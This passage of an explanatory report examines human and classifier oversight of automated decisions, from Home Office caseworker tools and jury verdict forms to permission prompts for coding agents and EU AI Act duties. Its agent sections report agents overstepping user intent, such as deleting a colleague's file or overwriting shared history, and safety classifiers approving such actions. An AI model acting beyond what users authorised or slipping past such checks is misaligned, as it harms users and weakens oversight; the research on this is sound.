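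This answers only some of the criticism. Caseworkers with no target for acceptances can still be under pressure to get through a certain number of cases, which would make the quicker answer attractive. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* refers to "punishing targets and casework backlogs", though it gives no figures for IPIC. The extra step after an acceptance matters more. If entering the action takes longer than filling in the rejection menu, accepting may be slower overall. But caseworkers who reject a recommendation must also update other records so that the tool doesn't recommend the same person again. Nobody has published how long accepting or rejecting takes.

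In 2024, the regulator accepted the Home Office's description of IPIC while deciding whether the department could withhold information. It was not deciding whether the tool complied with data protection law. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reported that the regulator was looking into the 2025 complaint, but no ruling had appeared by early December 2026. In November 2026, the regulator reprimanded the Home Office over a different system, a border system called Helios. According to the ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026), staff had no dedicated way to report inaccurate records in Helios.

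No published experiment isolates the effect of IPIC's one-sided rule. A high acceptance rate wouldn't show that the rule made caseworkers more likely to accept recommendations, because they should accept most of them anyway if most are right.

### What two extra minutes can do

A simple calculation shows when such a rule could matter. Suppose a rejection takes two minutes longer than an acceptance, and the reviewer thinks there is a probability *p* that the recommendation is wrong. Let *H* be how bad a wrong acceptance seems to her and *F* how bad a wrong rejection seems, both measured in minutes of her own time that she would give up to avoid it. Accepting has an expected cost of *pH*. Rejecting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, plus the two minutes. She does better to reject when

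*p* > (*F* + 2) ÷ (*H* + *F*)

Without the extra work, the threshold would be *F* ÷ (*H* + *F*). The table shows three reviewers who all consider a wrong acceptance three times as bad as a wrong rejection, but who care about mistakes to different degrees:

| Wrong acceptance (*H*) | Wrong rejection (*F*) | Doubt needed with equal work | Doubt needed if rejecting takes 2 minutes more |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
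| 300 minutes | 100 minutes | 25% | 25.5% |
| 30 minutes | 10 minutes | 25% | 30% |
| 3 minutes | 1 minute | 25% | 75% |

The rule hardly affects a reviewer who takes mistakes very seriously. A reviewer who no longer cares much will let a request through unless she is at least 75% sure it is wrong. If a wrong acceptance bothers her no more than two minutes of extra work, she will never reject anything. The rule therefore does the most damage among tired or indifferent reviewers, who most need a push to look harder.

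*H* and *F* measure what the reviewer feels, not the harm itself. A wrongful detention is far worse for the detained person than losing 300 minutes, but the caseworker may never hear about it. She does feel the loss of two minutes from her own day, and a quota would make that loss matter more to her. Fear of blame can also affect her decision, since a reviewer who accepts a bad recommendation can blame the tool, but one who wrongly rejects a good recommendation has signed a personal explanation.

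The size of the effect also depends on how many requests fall between the two thresholds. For the reviewer in the middle row, the rule changes her decision only on requests she thinks are between 25% and 30% likely to be wrong. If nearly all requests look plainly fine or plainly bad to her, the rule changes almost nothing. People also don't do this arithmetic in their heads. Two minutes of dull typing may put them off more than we would calculate, or become such a habit that they barely notice it.

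### Kentucky's rule for judges

A 2011 Kentucky law offers a partial test of what happens when experienced decision-makers must give a reason for departing from a recommendation. The law required judges to consider a risk score when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. For defendants with low or moderate scores, the default became release without money bail. Judges could depart from the default if they gave a reason, and a few words could be enough.

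Judges still departed from the recommendations very often. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), the legal scholar Megan Stevenson estimated that about nine in ten defendants would have been released without money bail at the first decision if judges had followed the recommendations. In practice, fewer than a third were. The law initially changed how judges set bail, but they gradually returned to their old habits.

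The calculation above suggests why such a small burden might have little effect. Judges may face public anger if someone they release commits a violent crime, but they seldom hear about it when they detain someone unnecessarily. The effort of writing "flight risk" is tiny compared with the fear of that anger. Kentucky judges resemble the reviewer in the top row, who takes mistakes very seriously and worries most about wrongly following a recommendation.

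In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), the economist Alex Albright found that judges were more likely to override the default for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants. Having to give a reason didn't prevent that difference, and a short stock phrase would do little to reveal it.

Kentucky's law introduced compulsory scores, the new default and the duty to explain departures together, so its results can't isolate the effect of requiring reasons. Departures might have been even more common without that duty. The results do show that requiring reasons needn't lead to mass acceptance of the default, at least among judges with long experience, secure authority and firm views. Caseworkers or reviewers with less standing may find it harder to disagree, so Kentucky is weak evidence that IPIC's rule is harmless.

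### Who should have to explain

A rule that requires reasons for only one decision can be a deliberate choice. Kentucky required them from judges who wanted to depart from release, which favoured the defendant's liberty. IPIC requires them from caseworkers who want to stop an enforcement action. If Lee's company worries most about irreversible changes to its database, it has more reason to make her explain approving such a change than rejecting one.

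Reversing the rule lowers the threshold for rejection. If an approval took the reviewer in the middle row two extra minutes, the doubt needed for a rejection would fall from 25% to 20%. The indifferent reviewer in the bottom row would reject everything, which would keep the database safe but make the agent useless.

Reasons for both answers would remove the bias if they took equally long, but the time adds up. Take the reviewer from the first section, who rejects 27 of her 200 daily requests. At two minutes each:

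| Requests that need a reason | Time per day |
|---|---:|
| Rejections only | 54 minutes |
| Approvals only | 5 hours 46 minutes |
| Every request | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| A random tenth, whatever the answer | 40 minutes |

A reviewer who has to write 200 explanations a day will soon be pasting in the same sentence. Requiring explanations for a random tenth of her decisions takes less work than a rule like IPIC's and doesn't favour either answer, provided that the software tells her which cases need one before she sees the agent's recommendation. If she found out only after choosing, she would again be defending a decision she had already made. Her explanations would also need a reader who checks whether she looked at the right evidence and has no preference about which answer she gave.

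The company would still want details of each fault she finds, so that someone can correct the agent. She could select them from a short menu when she rejects an action, provided that approving one took about as much effort. For example, she might have to select the backup she checked before she could approve. That would be harder to do without looking than typing "seems fine". The accountability experiments make these arrangements plausible, but nobody has tested them on people who approve AI agents' actions.

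## Repeated approve-or-deny prompts for AI agents

A coding agent writes software and runs it on a person's computer. A single command can delete files or publish a password, so many coding agents ask for permission before they act. Each request is a **permission prompt**, a form of binary approval. Unlike Dana Lee, the person who answers it is usually the one who gave the agent its task.

### What the person sees

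Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for permission before every file change and shell command (a typed instruction to the computer), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. If the agent wants to run `python3 setup.py`, for example, it shows the developer the command and waits for them to approve or reject it. The developer can also choose "don't ask again". Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes a newer option, "Yes, and switch to auto mode", which lets a second AI model, called a classifier, allow or block each later action. Both of these options also approve the current command.

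An approval prompt shows the command but not what it will do. `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in that file. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) uses this example in an analysis of 290 user reports about agents. Uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of the reports. Automatic approval contributed to 80, and some users had turned it on to escape hundreds of prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that products show more detail for file edits and whole plans than for single commands, which usually appear as one bare line.

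### Why a high approval rate proves little

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August, the figure in its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* was 97%, which the company took as a sign that many users were approving by reflex. This is **approval fatigue**, in which people pay less attention to prompts as they see more of them.

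Like the acceptance rate in IPIC, the approval rate can't show this on its own. Suppose 30 of 1,000 commands are dangerous. A perfect reviewer rejects those 30 and approves the other 97%, with a false approval rate of 0%. A reviewer who pays no attention and rejects 30 commands at random also approves 97%, but stops only about one dangerous command on average, which is a false approval rate of 97%.

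The prompts that people answer are also a biased sample of what agents do. By June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules to approve some shell commands automatically. Anthropic also found that 62% of users had turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. The rise from 93% to 97% could therefore reflect changes in the agent, its users or the mix of prompts, as well as growing fatigue.

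### A dangerous command among ordinary ones

Better evidence comes from planting a dangerous command and counting how many people stop it. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring.

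They stopped the command 143 times (13.6%). The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the full comparison:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Letting either the testers or the classifier stop a command would have raised the share stopped only from 89.0%, with the classifier alone, to 89.6%. The testers stopped just six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. They would have stopped about 16 if their errors had been independent of the classifier's, so the commands it missed seem to have been harder for people too.

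Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start. Fatigue within the session also can't explain why about five in six testers approved the command near the beginning. They may have brought a habit of approving from their own work, or not understood what they were reading.

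The setting could have made people look worse or better than they are. The testers had nothing of their own at risk, so some may have recognised the danger and assumed that it didn't matter there. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual.

The study also gives no false rejection rate for the testers or the classifier. A classifier that blocked 89% of *all* commands would have gotten the same score. Anthropic's March tests suggest the classifier wasn't doing this, since it blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents. But those tests used different actions and an earlier version of the classifier.

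Anthropic published the August results to justify making auto mode the default for most of its paying users. The programmer Willison (2026) accepted that asking people for constant confirmation doesn't keep them safe, but pointed out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands and asked for more independent verification of the company's security claims.

Anthropic's data from real use are weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. An AI model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have done different kinds of work. Because the percentages cover only flagged sessions, auto mode could also look safer if the safety systems flagged harmless sessions more often in that mode, even if harm were equally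 common in both.

### Fatigue or too little information?

In independent surveys, many developers say they approve actions without paying much attention. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 20.6% said they approve by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. In a much smaller survey, reported in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 people said they read prompts carefully, while 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them.

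Developers who carefully review their agents' code don't seem to be much more careful about approving the agents' actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review, perhaps because heavy users both hear of more incidents and see more prompts. However, the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

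*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracked reviewers' behavior over time. They were reviewing pull requests, which are proposed sets of code changes, rather than single commands. Approval rates rose by 9.1 percentage points among 241 reviewers of GitHub Copilot's work and by 3.8 points among 95 reviewers of work by another agent, Devin. The study's analysis of how much effort reviewers put into their comments suggested that the rise came from habituation rather than from learning that the agents were reliable.

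An experiment suggests that people also approve harmful actions when they have had little time to tire. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers each decide 12 requests from an agent, half of them malicious. In one scenario, a user wants to send an auditor summary totals only, but the agent has built the attachment from the raw invoices. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look acceptable, so the reviewer can detect the problem only by connecting the request with earlier steps. Each group of 20 saw a different prompt:

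| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests rejected | Median time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the action's combined effect | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 s |

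Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. The difference between the last two prompts was uncertain, since the adjusted results were compatible with anything from 19.7 percentage points fewer false approvals to 3.8 points more. The fullest prompts took about twice as long as the shortest one. At Lee's 200 requests a day, that would add roughly an hour of reading, which could itself cause fatigue. Because half of the requests were malicious, the volunteers had more reason to stay alert than someone who sees a dangerous command once a month.

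If the number of prompts is the main problem, people should do better when software removes the routine ones. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this on a small scale. People from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions. One group decided on every action. For another group, an AI model approved eight harmless actions and left people to decide on the other ten, including all seven that went too far. The first group approved 40% of those seven actions and the second approved 46%, so there was no sign that fewer prompts made people stricter. However, 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone. Some people may also have been happy to accept an unrequested action, since more than 80% of each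 group let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight.

### Approving an action or a plan

Claude Code can also propose a whole plan before it changes anything. The developer can approve the plan and switch to auto mode, approve it and then review each edit, or choose "No, keep planning" and say what to change. Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this difference as a sign that users examine plans more closely.

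Part of the difference may arise simply because a plan contains many actions. Suppose a developer objects to 3% of actions and rejects any plan that contains one of them. If the objections are independent, the developer will reject 39% of 16-action plans (1 − 0.97¹⁶), even without examining each action more closely.

People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger. A plan may be clumsy, incomplete or aimed at the wrong problem, and choosing "No, keep planning" is closer to asking for a second draft than to refusing permission. Rejecting a plan wastes little work, since the agent hasn't started the task. Developers may also ask for a plan because they want to discuss the approach. The 39% figure shows that people will push back when the options encourage it, but it doesn't show whether they notice dangerous steps. To find that out, researchers would have to plant the same dangerous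 step in both plans and single prompts.

Individual actions still need checks after a plan is approved. "Remove the old test files" may be a sensible step, but the command that carries it out may delete the wrong folder. However, a prompt about one action can hide a danger that arises from several steps together, as in the invoice example. It also leaves unclear what a "no" means. A developer who rejects a deletion may object to that command or to deleting anything at all, and an agent that assumes the objection is only to the command may look for another way to delete the files. Salerno and colleagues therefore recommend letting users distinguish between rejecting an action and rejecting an approach.

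### When a classifier gives the routine verdicts

In auto mode, harmless actions such as reading files and editing them inside the project run without a classifier check. For most other actions, the classifier first gives a quick verdict that errs towards blocking, then reasons longer about anything it has flagged. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its verdict.

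In Anthropic's tests, the quick verdict alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of the 10,000 real actions. Adding the second stage's longer reasoning cut this to 0.4%, but raised the false approval rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With only 52 cases, the true false approval rate with both stages could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (the pull request) as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic conceded in March that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for people who carefully check every action, and in August it still recommended human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

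The gain is clearest for people who weren't checking carefully anyway. The classifier's block rate in the August study didn't fall as sessions grew longer. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default. Anthropic also found that business users of auto mode completed about 25% more pull requests, though the most productive teams may have adopted it first.

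People still have to decide some cases. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually tries another way, but after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the prompts return. If one in every 1,000 actions were dangerous, then at the March error rates the classifier would block about eight dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones of every 10,000 actions. About five in six blocks would be false alarms, and someone who reviewed them might learn to override the classifier.

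A classifier may also lack information that the user has. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the checkers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code on 128 maintenance tasks with deliberately ambiguous instructions. The tasks came from a benchmark that *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) had used earlier to test Claude Code's auto mode. In one task, a user asked the agent to remove old experiment files but did not say that colleagues' files were off limits. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's file, and the checker approved.

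During these tasks, the checkers approved 54–93% of the actions that went too far and blocked 10–37% of the legitimate ones. Claude Code's checker blocked 46% of the former and 37% of the latter, so it could barely tell them apart. The researchers then added the missing limits to the instructions and had the checkers judge the same actions again. The first column for each kind of error comes from a repeat run with the original instructions, and the false approvals cover all the actions that had gone too far:

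| Checker | False approvals, original | False approvals, limits stated | False rejections, original | False rejections, limits stated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

These results are consistent with the 89% in Anthropic's study, which used obviously dangerous commands. Here, 132 of the 143 actions that went too far broke a rule that appeared neither in the instructions nor in anything the agent had looked up. Stronger models didn't solve the problem. The person who wrote the instructions would often know the missing rule, but Yang and colleagues didn't test people, so nobody knows whether users would have stopped more of these actions or approved them too.

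When all three agents repeated the 128 tasks with the limits stated at the start, none proposed an action that exceeded them. This suggests that, in Lee's merge, asking the employee whether "tidy up" includes deleting records might prevent more harm than asking Lee to approve each deletion. But Yang and colleagues took their limits from the benchmark's answer key, and real users would have to come up with their own.

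Yan's experiment shows that people may be reluctant to commit in advance. A third group, of 35 people, set rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the agent asked, they approved 67% of the actions that went beyond the task. Overall, this group blocked 40% of such actions, compared with 60% in the group that set no rules and decided on every action.

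## What the form leaves on record for review

An appeal court that suspects a jury made a mistake may have little evidence except the verdict form, and a company investigating a disastrous merge may have only the log of Dana Lee's approval. What either can find out depends on what the form required the jury or reviewer to record.

### What an appeal court can do with a verdict

Rosa Ortiz lost her defamation case because the jury thought Paul Hale had taken reasonable care. Suppose she appeals and shows that the judge explained reasonable care wrongly. If the jury had returned a general verdict, the appeal judges couldn't tell whether the mistake had affected it. The jurors might have relied on the wrong explanation, or they might have decided that the accusation was true and never considered how careful Hale was.

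The judges can see from the special verdict form that Ortiz won the first four questions and lost only the fifth. They could order a new trial on just Hale's care and any damages, if a second jury could fairly decide those issues separately from the rest. If the trial judge's mistake had concerned truth, they could let the verdict stand, because Ortiz won that question.

In California, a general verdict is hard to overturn for lack of evidence but easier to overturn for a mistake of law. Gusdorff explains that the appeal court assumes the jury found every essential fact in the winner's favour. If the verdict covers several claims, it stands as long as the evidence supports one of them. The court can't make the same assumption when the judge gave the jury a wrong legal theory, because jurors can notice missing evidence but aren't trained to spot bad law. If the court can't tell whether the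 jury relied on that theory, it often has to reverse.

With a special verdict, the court doesn't assume findings that the jury didn't state. In *Myers Building Industries v. Interface Technology*, a 1993 case that Gusdorff describes, the owner of a building and its main contractor sued each other for breach of contract, fraud and other wrongs. The jury found that the owner had broken the contract and awarded the contractor punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a plaintiff. But the verdict form had no question about fraud, and a breach of contract alone doesn't justify punitive damages in California. The Court of Appeal struck out that award and left the rest of the judgment in place. With a general verdict, the court might have assumed a finding of fraud and upheld the award.

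Separate findings can also contradict each other. In *Trejo v. Johnson & Johnson* (2017), a California jury found that the makers of the painkiller Motrin had negligently failed to warn of its dangers. It also found them not liable under a second rule, which can make a manufacturer pay for an inadequate warning even if it wasn't negligent. The Court of Appeal couldn't reconcile the two findings, so it ordered a new trial on the two warning claims only. Rotter (2026), in *The Perils of Special Verdict Forms*, notes that such contradictions can arise when several claims have similar elements, and that California courts don't presume in favour of upholding a contradictory verdict.

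Jurors using a general verdict form could reason just as inconsistently as the jurors in these cases, but the form would not record it. The reversals therefore don't show that juries make more mistakes on special verdict forms, and comparing reversal rates could make general verdicts look more reliable than they are.

Many of these defects are easy to fix if someone notices them in time. Wax (2024), in *Don't Wait—Make The Jury Redeliberate*, advises lawyers to check the completed form before the judge discharges the jury, while the jurors can still fill a gap or resolve a contradiction. A lawyer who waits may lose the right to object. Gusdorff says this rule discourages lawyers from keeping quiet about a flaw so they can raise it if they lose.

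Software could make this check as soon as Lee submits an approval form, flagging problems such as a blank answer or a tick beside "deletes nothing" on a request to delete 1,140 records. Catching the mistake early matters even more here than in court, because an appeal can cancel a judgment, but no later review can restore deleted records that nobody backed up.

### Why US criminal courts resist written questions

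American courts have mostly opposed separate findings in criminal trials, where any help in finding mistakes might seem most needed. The best-known explanation is in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit's *United States v. Benjamin Spock* (1969). Spock, a famous paediatrician, and three other opponents of the Vietnam War had appealed against their convictions for conspiring to help young men resist the draft. The court cleared Spock and one other defendant because the evidence against them was too weak. It ordered a new trial for the remaining two because the trial judge had put ten written questions to the jury.

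The court begins by noting that a judge may direct a civil jury to find for the plaintiff if the evidence is one-sided enough, but may never order a criminal jury to convict, however strong the evidence. That rule would do little to protect defendants if the judge could lead the jury to a conviction through a series of questions.

The court said that the jury, as "the conscience of the community", must be free to look at more than logic. It was answering the objection that, if the law is logical and the questions are proper, leading jurors to the logical answer should be good. The court was protecting **jury nullification**, a jury's power to acquit someone who is guilty under the law and the evidence.

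History gives some support to the fear that judges could use special verdicts to take this power away. Sood recounts the English case of Dudley and Stephens, two shipwrecked sailors who killed and ate a member of their crew in 1884. The public admired them for surviving, but officials wanted a conviction that would deter other sailors. The court expected the jury to acquit, so it had the jurors state only the facts. The judges then found the two men guilty of murder.

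The questions in Spock's trial were also poor examples of written questions, because they asked for conclusions about the charge instead of separate facts. The first asked whether the defendants had "unlawfully, knowingly and wilfully conspired" to counsel men to refuse military service, and the next two replaced "counsel" with "aid" and "abet". An appeal court would have learned little from a "yes" about what the jurors believed each defendant had done.

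Later courts have differed over how far to take the ruling. In *Heald v. S Mullaney* (1974), the First Circuit, which had decided Spock's appeal, held that special questions had not made a Maine state trial fundamentally unfair, even though they broke the state's own procedure. The Third Circuit has held that criminal courts disfavour special verdicts but that no absolute rule forbids them. By contrast, the Kansas Supreme Court, in a ruling Nepveu quotes, held that juries in criminal trials may not receive special questions at all, because the legislature meant to preserve juries' power to defy the law and the facts.

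Sood's 2023 survey of more than 1,600 people also tested whether respondents shared the courts' view. Most of the ten groups surveyed, including defence lawyers and members of the public, on average supported written questions followed by an overall verdict and expected this form to help defendants. Only prosecutors and judges preferred the general verdict on average, and even they didn't expect written questions to disadvantage defendants.

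A survey of opinions can't show how the questions would affect verdicts, but it does weaken the claim that courts protect defendants by refusing the questions, because most defense lawyers would like to have them. Sood adds that nullification is rare, while every criminal trial depends on whether the prosecution has proved each element of the crime. She also notes that judges routinely try to prevent nullification in other ways.

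None of this helps a defendant who plainly broke an unpopular law and whose best hope is a sympathetic jury. The simplest answer is to let defendants choose whether the jury answers written questions. The Spock ruling leaves room for this. The court accepted that defendants may waive even fundamental rights, and it distinguished earlier cases in which special findings were meant to benefit defendants who didn't object to them. Yet Sood reports that trial courts usually refuse written questions even when the defendant asks for them, and it is hard to see how that protects the defendant.

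### What a convicted person must be able to understand

The European Court of Human Rights considered the same question from the defendant's side in *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010, available on the Swedish legal website lagen.nu). A Belgian jury had convicted Richard Taxquet of murdering a politician and attempting to murder the politician's partner. He stood trial with seven other people for more than two months. The jury answered 32 questions, only four of which concerned him, and it answered "yes" to all four.

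The court held that jurors don't have to give reasons, but that the accused and the public must be able to understand the verdict. Clear directions from the judge, precise questions and a right of appeal can help make this possible. All three were inadequate in Taxquet's case. The four questions about him had the same wording as those about the other defendants and mentioned no specific facts, so he couldn't tell what the jury thought he had done or which evidence had convinced it. He also had no ordinary appeal. The court found his trial unfair.

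The European Court of Human Rights contrasted Taxquet's case with that of Maurice Papon, a French official whose jury had answered 768 questions. Those answers were precise enough to make up for the lack of reasons. Their precision mattered more than their number, since 768 questions as vague as Taxquet's would have explained very little. An approval form with forty boxes, each as vague as "risk acceptable", would also explain very little.

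An earlier panel of the court had gone further in 2009, holding that a verdict should indicate the precise reasons for each answer. Belgium responded with a law under which the professional judges and the jurors write down the main reasons together. In a separate opinion, Judge Jebens doubted that this would help, because the judges take no part in reaching the verdict and the reasons they help write may not reflect what the jurors thought.

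A later Belgian case shows how much of a verdict's explanation can come from people other than the jurors. According to the legal database Lexploria, a panel decided in 2015 that a convicted woman could understand her verdict by reading together the questions to the jury, the judgment that set her sentence, and the judgment of Belgium's highest court on her appeal. The full court agreed in 2016 that her trial had been fair. These sources may be enough for a convicted person to follow the case, but a court checking whether the jurors made a mistake needs to know what the jurors themselves found.

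### What the law requires of AI oversight

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight and record-keeping for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the people who oversee such a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, and to watch for faults. They must also be able to override its output or stop the system, and to stay aware of **automation bias**, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires organisations that use the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

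Articles 12, 19 and 26 require that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically, and that the companies that supply and use them keep the logs under their control for at least six months. For most systems, these articles don't require the log to include a reviewer's reasons, or even the reviewer's name. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, and the log must identify them.

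None of these duties applies yet. An amending regulation of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready:

| High-risk systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, credit scoring and asylum decisions | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

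Even then, if a model of system was already lawfully on the market, a company can keep selling it without meeting the new duties until its design changes significantly. The European Commission may also limit duties for AI in products where they overlap with equally protective product laws. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems had appeared, the one on quality management. Lee's database agent probably falls outside these rules, because tidying customer records isn't one of the listed uses.

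Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise how the Act divides responsibility. The duty to make awareness of automation bias possible falls mainly on the company that supplies the system, but much of the bias may come from how the buyer uses it. For instance, a supplier can put a warning on Lee's screen, but it doesn't set her quota of 200 requests a day. Awareness is also difficult to enforce, because a log can prove that she saw the warning without showing whether it affected her decisions.

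Data protection law already applies, but only to decisions about people. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing someone credit. A company can't avoid this rule by having an employee approve everything the software recommends. According to guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, human involvement has to be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

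The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 set a similar test, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The ICO, the UK regulator, had already warned in its AI guidance that a decision may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output.

A click alone would be unlikely to meet these tests. It can prove that a particular person approved a particular recommendation at a particular time, but not that the person reviewed it carefully. That uncertainty counts against the organisation, because the GDPR and its UK version require it to show that it complies. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered cases in which Uber had closed drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court wasn't satisfied that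 their involvement had been much more than symbolic.

But a company could add to the click evidence of what the reviewer saw, how long the case was open, how often reviewers disagree with the system and whether their rejections take effect. The UK Home Office would need such evidence for the IPIC recommendations that caseworkers accept without explanation.

Article 86 of the AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system on the Act's list contributes to a decision that seriously affects them. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision, which resembles the standard in *Taxquet*. A company that has kept only a record of clicks would have to reconstruct its explanation afterwards, much as Belgian judges had to do for juries.

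### Reasons made up afterwards, and blame

A fuller record may still be misleading. Lee could decide in two seconds and then fill in the list to match her decision, and an AI assistant could write her a persuasive paragraph even faster. Liu and Li's experiment with Chinese judges suggests that legal reasons that look sound can hide an improper influence, and an AI judge's written critique may not match its verdict. A company with thousands of such paragraphs on file might look more careful than one with thousands of clicks, even if its decisions were no better.

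The company could also use the record against Lee. Suppose the form makes her tick "I have confirmed that a recent backup exists", and she ticks it without looking. If the merge then goes wrong, the log will show that she confirmed the backup, but not that the company gave her less than two and a half minutes per request or that her manager complained when she rejected too many. Madeleine Clare Elish, in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), compares people in this position to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. They take the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails.

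In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) argues more broadly that people often cannot do the checking such policies expect of them, so the policies can make a flawed system look safe while moving responsibility away from those who chose to use it. Green would instead make the institution justify using the system and show that the proposed oversight works. On this view, adding boxes to Lee's form could make matters worse, since each tick is one more statement she can be blamed for.

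The first part of this objection has no full answer, because no record can show what really moved a person to decide. But a reviewing body can still do a great deal. The judges in Ortiz's appeal can check whether the evidence supports the findings and whether the findings support the result, without needing to know whether a juror disliked her.

Lee's answers should allow the same kind of check. An investigator can check "The backup finished at 02:10 today" against the backup system, but can't disprove "The change seemed safe." If the statement about the backup is true, the company can recover its records whatever Lee was thinking. Such a check may miss bias, because a biased reviewer can cite true facts selectively. An investigator would have to look for bias across many decisions, as Albright did when she compared Kentucky judges' treatment of Black and white defendants with similar risk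 scores.

Meeting the second part of the objection takes a record of the company's choices as well as Lee's:

| What the record holds | What an investigator can check |
|---|---|
| The request, the facts and any recommendation, exactly as Lee saw them | Whether she could have noticed the problem |
| Her first answers and any later changes, each with a time | Whether she gave her findings before or after her decision |
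| The evidence behind each critical answer | Whether the answer was true |
| The combining rule and the name of the person who set it | Whether the merge ran because of Lee's findings or because of the rule |
| Her options, her workload and what happened to her earlier rejections | Whether she had real power to stop the merge |
| What the agent did after the approval | Whether it did what she had approved |

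Suppose the merge wipes out the order histories of 300 customers. The bare log shows only that Lee approved it at 10:42. The fuller record might show that the request never mentioned order histories, that she had 40 other requests waiting, and that her manager had overruled her last two rejections of similar merges. That would give the investigator good reason to question the manager and whoever designed the request screen. But the record might also show that Lee had a clear warning about order histories and plenty of time, yet approved the merge after four seconds, which would count against her. People will trust a record that clears her only if it could have shown that she was at fault.

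Software should save much of this record automatically, including the screen, the times, the rule and the length of the queue, so that Lee doesn't have to type it. That also makes it harder for anyone to change the account later. But the record will also show in detail how she works. If the company uses the times to rank its reviewers by speed, it will encourage the quick approvals that the record should help to expose.

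The company also controls the log, and it has reasons to prefer an account in which Lee made the mistake. She should therefore be able to see her own record and add to it, for example by noting that she had asked for more time. After serious harm, someone outside her chain of management should examine the record. Six months may be too short a time to keep it, since a customer might not notice a missing order history until making a warranty claim a year later. These measures follow from the court cases and criticisms above, but no experiment has tested whether they lead investigators to place blame more fairly.

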